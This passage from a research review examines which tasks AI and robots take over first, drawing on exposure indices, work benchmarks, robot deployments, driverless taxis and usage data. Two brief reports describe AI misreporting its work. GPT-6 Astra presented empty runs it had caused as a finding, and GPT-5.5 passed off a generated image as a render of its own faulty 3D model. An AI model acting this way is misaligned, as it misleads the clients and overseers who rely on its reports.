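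In each of the three jobs, employers first automated the most frequent and uniform task: connecting local calls, moving the lift and paying out cash. Workers still handled the exceptions and much of the contact with customers. Both the explicit-rules theory and the relative-cost theory predict this, because a task that hardly varies is easier to program, and a machine repays its cost sooner if it takes over a task that people do thousands of times a day.

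Telephone operators kept work because the machines could not connect some calls, and bank tellers kept work because banks opened new branches. Lift operators had little left to do once the lift ran itself, and other staff could do it. Partial automation seems to preserve a job when the remaining tasks fill a working day or when lower costs bring in many more customers, though either condition may be temporary.

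The choice of cases limits how far this pattern can be generalized. Historians write about telephone operators because a machine took over their main task, and hardly anyone writes about automation in a trade where it didn't happen. All three jobs also involved serving the public. These cases cannot show whether manual work is generally automated before office work, or how often employers automate the difficult part of a job first, as happened with taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets.

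In all three jobs, customers also took over part of the work. They dialled the number, pressed the button for the floor or typed in the amount, and could usually tell at once if something had gone wrong. A caller who reaches a stranger knows the connection is wrong, so the telephone company does not need an operator to check it. A shareholder reading a company's accounts cannot tell at once that they contain an error. Removing the person who checks is therefore riskier in auditing than it was at the switchboard, even if machines make equally few mistakes in both.

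## Ratings of which tasks AI can do

Job records show the effects of a machine only after employers have used it for some years. To get an earlier view of AI, researchers take a list of tasks, usually from O\*NET, and have people or AI models rate how much AI could help with each one. These exposure ratings are evidence about the order in which AI becomes able to do tasks, not about adoption or job loss. The raters judge each task from a written description, without watching an AI system attempt it.

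### How the ratings are made

In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock scored O\*NET tasks for "suitability for machine learning". They looked for features that help a program learn from examples, such as clear inputs and outputs, plenty of digital data and quick feedback on mistakes. These features suit programs that classify or predict (such as one that flags doubtful insurance claims) better than programs that write. As Schaal recounts, they found that most occupations had some suitable tasks but machine learning could take over very few occupations completely.

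Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated human abilities instead of tasks. They started with a list of AI applications, such as image recognition, and surveyed people about how closely each application related to each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as near vision or written comprehension. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

Exposure = Σ (*R*<sub>a</sub> × *I*<sub>a</sub> × *L*<sub>a</sub>) / Σ (*I*<sub>a</sub> × *L*<sub>a</sub>)

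*R*<sub>a</sub> is how closely ability *a* relates to the technology, *I*<sub>a</sub> is how important the ability is in the occupation, and *L*<sub>a</sub> is the level of the ability the occupation needs.

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied this formula to robots. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and route planning, and had an AI model rate how each one related to each ability. "Problem sensitivity", the ability to tell when something is wrong, scored 7.80 out of 16, while manual dexterity scored 7.00 and written expression 0.31. The model was instructed to assume that the robot already had each capability, whether or not present robots do, so the score for problem sensitivity means that a working robot would have to notice problems. Because this ability is central to inspection, inspectors may look highly exposed to robots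 even if no present robot can find a cracked weld.

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues used a more concrete test, asking whether a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, at equal quality. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 gave each task one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No such saving | 0 |
| E1 | A general-purpose AI system is enough | 1 |
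| E2 | The saving needs additional software | δ |
| E3 | The saving needs the ability to interpret images | δ |

The weight δ is usually one half, but changing it can greatly affect a job's exposure. Suppose an auditor spends a quarter of the week drafting reports (E1), half comparing payments with records inside clients' systems (E2), and a quarter interviewing managers (E0). If tasks count in proportion to their time, the auditor's exposure is 0.25 + 0.5 × δ. That is 0.25 if only the chatbot counts (δ = 0), 0.50 with the usual weight, and 0.75 if software that nobody has built yet counts in full (δ = 1).

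### Newer ratings

Many policy analyses still use the 2023 scores. Cohere (2026), an AI company, objects that such scores describe particular AI systems at a particular moment. Mouchel and colleagues replaced them with ratings by seven AI models that anyone can download. The models had to rate tasks for a hypothetical 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They also had to split each task into two to five parts and base the label on the part that takes most of the time. For example, if AI can write up an electrician's repair in seconds but the repair takes all morning, the task gets E0.

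GPT-4 rated a chatbot alone as enough for 13.5% of tasks, and six of the seven new models gave a higher share. But the new models put only 12 to 24% of tasks in the two classes that need something more, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4. The number of exposed workers therefore depends on δ. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, using the version of the new index that excludes data on actual AI use.

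| Weight δ | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Someone could use these figures to argue that exposure has more than doubled since 2023 or that it has fallen by a third. Mouchel and colleagues point out that more evidence about AI can't settle the right value of δ, because δ is how much credit to give to software that doesn't exist yet.

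The choice of AI model matters even more. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 tasks in each of 25 British occupation groups, with the same instructions. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models agreed much more closely on which tasks were more exposed, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are in opposite orders.) Raising the time saving that one model had to look for from 25% to 50% cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but hardly changed the ranking. Estimates of the percentage of jobs that AI can do are therefore very unreliable. The rankings are more reliable, and they are what matters for the order of automation.

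The latest index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, is *Generative AI and jobs a refined global index of occupational exposure* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers relied more on people than the other new indices do. They used Polish labour data, a survey of workers and reviews by experts. They then used AI models to extend the survey's scores and balance out differences between experts and people who do the jobs, according to EUI's *ILO Working Paper*. Párraga Pérez's summary of the index (2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure and 3.3% are in jobs at the highest of four levels. The share with some exposure is 34% in rich countries and 11% in poor ones because the mix of jobs differs, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. Clerical work is among the most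 exposed. In its announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO considers it more likely that AI will change exposed jobs than replace them.

### Schaal's index

Most indices are about a particular generation of technology and go out of date with it. Schaal tried to avoid this by rating features of the task that should make it easy or hard for any AI system. The index builds on Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox and uses four factors:

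- Performance variance (*PV*) is how much trained people in the same job differ in productivity. By Erdil's rule, a wide gap means that AI should take over the task earlier.
- Data abundance (*DA*) is how many digital examples of the task exist.
- Tacit knowledge (*TK*) is how much the task depends on experience that people find hard to put into words. Tasks that need little of it score high.
- The algorithmic gap (*AG*) is how far the human brain is better suited to the task than a neural network, as it is for touch and movement. Tasks where the brain has little advantage score high.

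Three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on each factor, with 2 the most automatable. An occupation's exposure is

*E* = Σ *w* × (*PV* + *DA* + *TK* + *AG*) / 4 ÷ Σ *w*

where the weight *w* is 2 for core tasks and 1 for the others. The scores in the following example are invented.

| Task | *PV* | *DA* | *TK* | *AG* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
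| Copying paper forms into a spreadsheet | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Judging whether a company has allowed enough for bad debts | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Rewiring an old house | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The factors can conflict. Copying forms is highly automatable although people hardly differ at it, and the bad-debt judgement loses points because it takes years of experience. In Schaal's results, too, tacit knowledge conflicts with the other three factors. Well-paid jobs score as more automatable overall but less automatable on tacit knowledge. If tacit knowledge counted for more than a quarter of the total, senior staff would probably rank lower.

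Schaal found that management, science and engineering jobs were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs the least. The five most exposed occupations included online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers. The five least exposed included riggers, quarry rock splitters and people who install and repair power lines. These results match Erdil's predictions well.

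The ratings are weaker support for the theory than they seem, because the instructions already contained much of it. To score the algorithmic gap, the models had to consider whether a task needed physical handling, and the instructions gave plumbing repairs as an example that should score 0. This made a low score for construction almost certain. The instructions also shaped the ratings of oversight, by using the inspection of an event venue as the example of a task with high tacit knowledge, since the inspector has to know where to look and the people running the venue may be hiding its faults. This is a sensible argument for why inspection is hard to automate, but it is Schaal's assumption rather than a finding from the ratings.

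Schaal's main evidence that the method works is that its ratings have a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, despite very different instructions. Ratings from the OpenAI and Anthropic models also agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81. Ratings from Google's smaller model agreed less. It successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks and tended to rate anyone called a "technician" as highly exposed, which is probably why pharmacy technicians appear among the five most exposed occupations.

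### An auditor, a factory inspector and an electrician

An auditor and a factory inspector both do oversight, but the auditor works mainly with documents and the inspector with objects. An electrician mostly does execution tasks by hand. The table shows how several indices rank the occupation groups that include these three jobs.

| Index | Auditor | Factory inspector | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
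| Felten and colleagues: language models, rank among 22 US job families | 3rd | 18th | 22nd |
| Sartor and colleagues: robots, rank among the same families | 18th | 4th | 1st |
| Henseke and colleagues: generative AI, percentile of British workers | 69th | 14th | 29th |

The US figures place the auditor in business and finance, the inspector in production and the electrician in construction. The British figures use four broad skill levels, which group the inspector with machine operators and labourers, and the electrician with other skilled trades, carers and sales staff. These groupings put the inspector above the electrician in one index of AI exposure and below in the other, so the rankings may reflect only the other jobs in each group. An inspector who reads drawings and writes up defects, for example, is not a typical production worker.

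Business and financial occupations, the group that includes auditors, score 0.52 in the 2023 ratings and 0.55 in Mouchel and colleagues' index after they adjusted it to match actual use of Claude. This is one of only two groups out of 22 whose score went up. Schaal's ratings place construction among the three least exposed categories.

On both AI indices in the table, the two oversight jobs, auditor and inspector, are much further apart than the inspector and the electrician. The ratings evidently depend on whether someone works with documents or with objects, and hardly at all on whether the product is a judgement. If the ratings are right, language models will be able to do much of an auditor's work before they can do a factory inspector's, as the strong reversal claim predicts. Robots would affect the inspector's group first. But the most important technology for factory inspection may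 be a fixed camera with image-recognition software, which is neither a language model nor a robot.

### What the disagreement means for the reversal claim

Across all 22 job families, the ranking by exposure to robots is almost the exact opposite of the ranking by exposure to language models, with a correlation of −0.93. Exposure to robots falls as pay and required education rise, while exposure to language models rises with both. Neither index has dates, so the correlation is not strong support for a reversal. Like the old patents, the indices cannot show how soon capable robots will follow capable language models.

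A comparison with indices of older technologies is more informative. The table gives the rank correlation of Henseke and colleagues' index with each of six earlier ones.

| Earlier index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: probability of automation | −0.58 |
| Webb: robot patents | −0.47 |
| Webb: software patents | 0.00 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: suitability for machine learning | 0.21 |
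| Webb: AI patents | 0.31 |
| Felten and colleagues (2021): AI applications | 0.80 |

Jobs highly exposed to generative AI tend to have low exposure to robots, which fits the claim that AI affects a different group of workers. But exposure to generative AI is unrelated to exposure to software. If AI were reversing what computers did in offices, the correlation would be clearly negative. The contrast people draw between AI and "earlier automation" therefore applies mainly to industrial robots and much less to the office software of the 1980s and 1990s.

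Schaal, by contrast, sees evidence of "a paradigm shift in automation patterns", because Schaal's new index has no positive relationship with most indices made before language models. That analysis puts nine earlier measures, including the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, into one equation, so each coefficient shows how one measure relates to Schaal's index when the other eight stay the same. Felten's index gets a slightly negative coefficient, but this could easily happen if it measured nearly the same thing as Eloundou's ratings and so added nothing to them. Henseke and colleagues' simple correlation of 0.80 suggests that it did, at least if their index and Schaal's are similar. Felten's 2021 index came out before ChatGPT and still ranks jobs much as the newest ratings do. Whether two indices agree seems to depend more on which technology they cover than on when researchers made them.

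The indices also disagree about which office work is most exposed. This matters more for the reversal claim than the gap between offices and building sites, because AI would depart from the pattern set by computers only if it reached managers and scientists before clerks. The ILO puts clerical work at the top, while Schaal's top categories are management, engineering and science. Yet Schaal also found higher exposure in occupations with more routine cognitive work when the other measures were held constant. Felten's index for language models ranks office and administrative support only ninth of 22 job families, behind law, finance and management. The 2023 ratings hardly separate clerical from professional work. Anthropic reports that, by those ratings, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration.

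The ratings are good evidence that current AI can help more with office work than with manual trades. They do not show whether AI will take over professional work before clerical work, and an index with three or four labels per task may be too coarse to show this.

### Do the raters share a bias?

Agreement between raters is reassuring only if they don't all make the same mistake. Henseke and colleagues express the problem as an equation, simplified here:

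rating = true exposure + shared bias + the rater's own bias + chance

Averaging several raters reduces the last two terms. Reliability is 0.75 for a single AI model and 0.96 for the average of nine. Adding models does not reduce the bias they share, which cannot be separated from true exposure using the ratings alone.

One possible source is the models' training, since they all learned from the same public debate about which jobs AI threatens and may be repeating it. Another is that every rater sees only a short description of the task. Work that sounds like handling text may seem easy because the description leaves out the parts that make it hard. Court reporters, who make the official record of a trial, seem to be an example. They scored 0.96 in the 2023 ratings, close to the maximum, but 0.21 in Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index. They have to get every word right while several people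 are talking, which makes the work harder for a language model than typing up speech sounds. General paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, presumably because examining a child takes more time than the paperwork.

The bias could also make manual work look harder to automate than it is. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do, mostly from business and technology publications. They warn that a low score for physical work may only mean that nobody has documented AI doing it. The British task list has a similar gap, covering about a third of all working time but only 17% of the time of machine operators, a group that includes many factory inspectors.

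Several comparisons suggest that AI models do not overrate what AI can do. Eloundou and colleagues published one set of scores by people and one by GPT-4, and Henseke and colleagues' index correlates about equally well with both, at 0.76 and 0.75. If AI models tended to overrate AI, the index should match GPT-4's scores better than the human ones. Newer models also do not consistently give higher scores than older ones. Three successive generations of Google's models gave average scores of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.29. Sartor and colleagues had seven people rate 50 of the pairs of robot capabilities and human abilities that their AI model had rated. The people scored 82% of the pairs higher than the model did but ranked them in much the same order.

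This answer doesn't address problems with O\*NET's task descriptions, because people and AI models read the same ones. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters knew language models well but had not worked in most of the occupations they rated. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly notes that agreement between exposure measures cannot rule out errors they share through O\*NET. O\*NET itself now draws on AI for some of its content. Its *Hybrid AI Ratings* describes using language models to rate the "work styles" that occupations require.

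Mouchel and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to have people with experience of an occupation rate a random sample of the tasks on which indices disagree. Oversight tasks would be good candidates. "Review the accounts for errors" sounds like reading, but the auditor also has to decide whom to believe and take responsibility for the answer. The models' average score fell from 0.47 to 0.31 when they were given the articles, an instruction to split up each task, and workplace details such as how much accuracy and other people's safety mattered in the occupation. Mouchel and colleagues did not test these additions separately, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from information about what was at stake in the work.

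## Tests of AI and robots on real work

Exposure ratings depend on raters imagining how AI would do a task. Researchers can also give AI the task and ask people who know the work to judge the result. These tests are better evidence than the ratings of the order in which AI becomes able to do tasks, though they don't show when employers will hand the work over. Most tests cover computer work, because researchers can quickly send the same file to many AI models, while testing a physical task such as folding a towel requires a robot and a space to run it in.

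### Thousands of written tasks

The broadest test is by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They selected O\*NET tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They turned 6,648 of these tasks into 12,078 concrete examples, gave each to five of 41 language models, and collected more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the job.

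The raters scored answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across all the models, including some small and old ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

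Mertens and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI improves suddenly on a few tasks at a time or gradually on many. They estimated how the chance of success depends on *T*, the time the task takes a person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(α + β × log₁₀ *T*)</sup>)

The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It was estimated at −0.27, but at −1.08 using data on research and software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If AI succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at 53% of ten-hour tasks with the first slope and 34% with the second.

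If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement can take it from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the rate falls gradually, the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a tide. They found a tide in written work, as they had in a preliminary version from March 2026 with about 3,000 tasks. With a tide, AI does not master short tasks before long ones, so the order in which employers hand over written tasks would depend more on factors such as how serious a mistake would be.

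The shallow slope may partly reflect the design of the test. Each prompt contained all the information the task needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. A two-week task that fits into such a prompt may have lost much of the work that made it take two weeks, such as finding the information. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt performance on long tasks most, which would make the slope steeper, but this doesn't address the effect of supplying the information. They think their results differ from METR's mainly because METR's tasks more often have a definite right answer.

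Success also varied between types of job.

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Production | 67.9% | 3.3 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
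| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The manual trades score highest only because the test leaves out their physical tasks. For example, it covers writing up a boiler repair, which AI can do better than it can draft a contract, but not the repair itself, which a person still has to do.

The comparison within the office is more useful, because the exposure ratings left it unclear whether AI would take over professional or clerical work first. In these tests, AI did better at clerical tasks than at those of managers, lawyers or financial specialists. Part of the gap arises because managers' tasks took about five times as long as clerks'. With a slope of −0.27, the clerks' figure would fall from 64% to about 59% if their tasks were as long as managers', compared with 56% for managers. Raters of legal work may also have had higher standards. Still,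 these results suggest that AI is taking over clerical work before professional work, as earlier office computers did.

If the trend continued, the best models would succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this an upper limit, because computing power may grow more slowly. But their data end in 2025, and AI improved very quickly on some other tests in 2026.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

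Two other tests use longer tasks and compare the results with a professional's. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and auditors, in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The median task takes an expert 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026).

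In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on 240 complete freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Most were past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. Three people compared each AI result with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

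The two tests at first gave very different impressions. In 2025, raters on GDPval preferred the best model's work to the professional's in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

The gap has since narrowed. In October 2025, the best AI agent (a system that works through many steps by itself) completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

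Better models explain only part of the increase up to July. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result. An employer could do the same, so the higher figure is a fair measure of what AI can do.

Windfall Trust attributes the difference in the tests' results to their instructions, because GDPval describes its tasks in detail and freelance clients often don't. This is probably only part of the answer, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that every brief in the Remote Labor Index, together with its files, contained enough information to complete the project. The index also has many projects in design, video, audio and architecture, while earlier tests mostly covered software, research and writing, which AI already did fairly well.

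### Which digital tasks lag

Longer software projects seem to give AI more chances to go wrong, but length does not explain the failures on the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on those projects was no lower when the work would take a person longer. AI took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but it failed at transcribing music and at testing a computer game while it was running, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly.

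Many of the difficult projects depend on seeing or hearing. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents often could not check their own work in architecture, games and web design. Their mistakes included an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI results and missing or incomplete parts in 36%. A milder form of Moravec's paradox may also apply to computer work, with text automated before sound and moving images. But AI also did well at separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment and at designing logos, so whether a task involves sound or images is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI.

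Unclear goals cause a different kind of failure. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested this by trying six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the best models met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty answers as a discovery about the models.

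Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Epoch did remove one task, making basic charts, because AI had become good enough at it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

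Unwritten context, such as which client dislikes surprises, is harder to study because including it in a prompt means writing it down. One of Epoch's tasks comes close to testing it. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style, but not every rule, and produced a crowded graphic where an Epoch designer drew a simple chart. Knowing the unstated rules of a house style resembles the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described, but a single example is weak evidence, and AI could well learn a house style as it learned handwriting.

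### Choosing experiments

Clear goals matter even in research, where workers are among the most highly educated. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a model. The AI under test proposed an experiment, a separate AI programmer carried it out, and the first AI used the results to choose the next one. Each attempt could use a single graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

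Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and with the same AI programmer. They compared the models with the best expert on each problem, in terms of how much computing each needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

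The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months throughout. AI has therefore become much faster at reaching a good result, but its best results have not improved as much. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with a clear score and quick feedback, the conditions under which AI learns best. Researchers often have to decide which problem is worth working on.

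In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. AI seems better at improving a solution step by step than at inventing a method, though this test has covered only one invention so far. This comparison may also soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities AI needs for this kind of research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

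### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Factory robots have welded and painted cars for decades by repeating the same motions on parts in the same position. Newer robots learn from examples and use cameras to adjust their movements, so they can cope with some variation.

In November 2025, the robot maker Figure reported that its human-shaped robots had worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina for 11 months, moving more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts from racks to a welding fixture. In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch. The company said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the kinds of items Amazon stores, at about the speed of its workers, and would leave the rest to a person.

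Homes are harder for robots because no two are alike. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though the robot still made mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned to have remote staff guide it through chores it had not yet learned.

These results come from the companies that make or use the robots, and none is based on a representative sample of paid manual jobs. A robot's 75% of items therefore can't be compared with an AI agent's 41% of freelance projects. The range of work is a better comparison. The same language model can attempt projects in 23 fields, from architecture to audio, whereas Figure's robots spent 11 months on one task in a building designed for making cars. On this evidence, AI in digital work was well ahead of robots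 in manual work in 2025. The size of the gap by late 2026 is less certain, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months and robots may have improved quickly too.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the main test of the claim that perception and movement are the last skills machines learn. In 2003, Autor and colleagues used driving through city traffic as an example of non-routine work. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of this project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. In early 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

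The cars also seem to drive safely. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

Driverless cars were carrying passengers through a city two years before ChatGPT was released, and five years before the best AI agent could complete more than one in forty freelance projects. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Moravec's paradox.

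A defender of the paradox can reply that driving is an unusually easy kind of movement. A car only has to steer, speed up and slow down on roads built for cars, without touching anything, while a mechanic has to reach into an engine and loosen a bolt without breaking it. The reply is good, but it narrows the paradox to handling objects, since driving a taxi in city traffic requires seeing nearly as much as any human worker does. The supply of data may explain the difference better. Cars with cameras can record millions of miles of driving, but nobody has a comparable record of what mechanics feel with their fingers.

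The order of adoption differed from the order of capability. Anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT on the day it came out, but Waymo has to equip cars, map streets and get permission in each new place. So most office workers could use AI for part of their work before most taxi drivers had a driverless competitor.

Waymo also employs people to answer questions that its cars send in confusing situations, such as an unusual road closure. These workers do part of what a driver used to do, but they oversee many cars.

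### Cost

A test can show that AI completes a project without showing that a client would save money by using it. Suppose a client tries an AI agent first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. The client saves money only if

*A* + *C* < *p* × *H*

where *A* is the cost of the AI, *C* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds and *H* is the freelancer's price. For the median project on the Remote Labor Index, *H* is $200.

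| Best agent | Chance of success | Most the client should spend on AI and checking |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $5 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $32 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $83 |

The Center for AI Safety let its best agent in July spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that spent the full amount would have been a bad deal for the median client, but it might have been worth using on projects worth more than about $1,000, if expensive projects are no harder for AI than cheap ones. In the first round, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value, so the expensive ones were probably harder.

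The cost of AI varies greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 chose experiments at far lower cost than an expert, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Someone who wants a label for a jam jar may be better off with a weaker model.

The same problem affects visual inspection, a common oversight task. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of building computer vision systems for tasks that people do by eye. They found that automation would be worth its cost to US firms for only 23% of this work, measured by wages. Their example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save the bakery at most $14,400 a year (5 × $48,000 × 0.06), which would not cover the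 cost of a custom system.

That estimate assumed that someone would adapt a system to each task. General AI models can now interpret photographs without being adapted, so the cost of starting has probably fallen, at least where mistakes do little harm. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when it pays to automate only part of a task, using more than 420 O\*NET tasks. A factory, for example, could let a camera pass the obviously good parts and leave the doubtful ones to an inspector, who would then check fewer but more difficult parts. The paper measures a task's difficulty by the number of separate visual judgements it needs and the number of categories in each. Helping a zoologist to identify animals may take one judgement but involve 500 possible species.

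### Reliability, integration and responsibility

An average success rate can also hide how rarely AI is reliable enough to work unchecked. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes. Even a system that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would complete ten steps in a row only 74% of the time (0.97<sup>10</sup>), if its mistakes are independent.

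Some mistakes are also hard to notice. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and make a realistic picture from it. It delivered a crude, malformed 3D model and a good picture that came from an image generator instead. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%, so the organisation still uses human judges.

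Employers also have to connect AI to their own files, programs and staff. Researchers usually do this work before a test begins. Mertens and colleagues warn that its cost may delay adoption, especially in small firms. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking with a client or working in a team, so its 41% is weak evidence about interpersonal tasks.

Tests leave out the consequences a company faces when its system causes harm in real use. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Cruise's cars could drive themselves through most of the city, but the accident and the company's handling of it affected the service's future more than all the trips they had completed.

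## Records of AI use and employment

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do. These records are the most direct evidence of the order in which workers and employers adopt AI for different tasks. Payroll data and labour surveys can show whether employment has fallen in the occupations that involve those tasks.

### How many people use AI at work

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures are compatible because a large company counts once in the first survey, while its employees count separately in the second.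 Some employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

Only 16% of employees used AI every day, though that is twice the 8% that Gallup found in 2025 (cited in Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI in the Enterprise*).

### The Copilot study

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed about 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's free chatbot, Bing Copilot, between January and September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which group similar tasks from different occupations.

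The researchers classified the user's goal separately from what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to mend a dishwasher, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the chatbot's is explaining. In 40% of conversations, none of the user's activities matched any of the chatbot's. A record of AI use in repair work may therefore mean only that a mechanic asked a question.

The researchers then gave each occupation a score for how applicable AI is to it:

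Applicability = Σ (*c*<sub>j</sub> × *s*<sub>j</sub> × *w*<sub>j</sub>)

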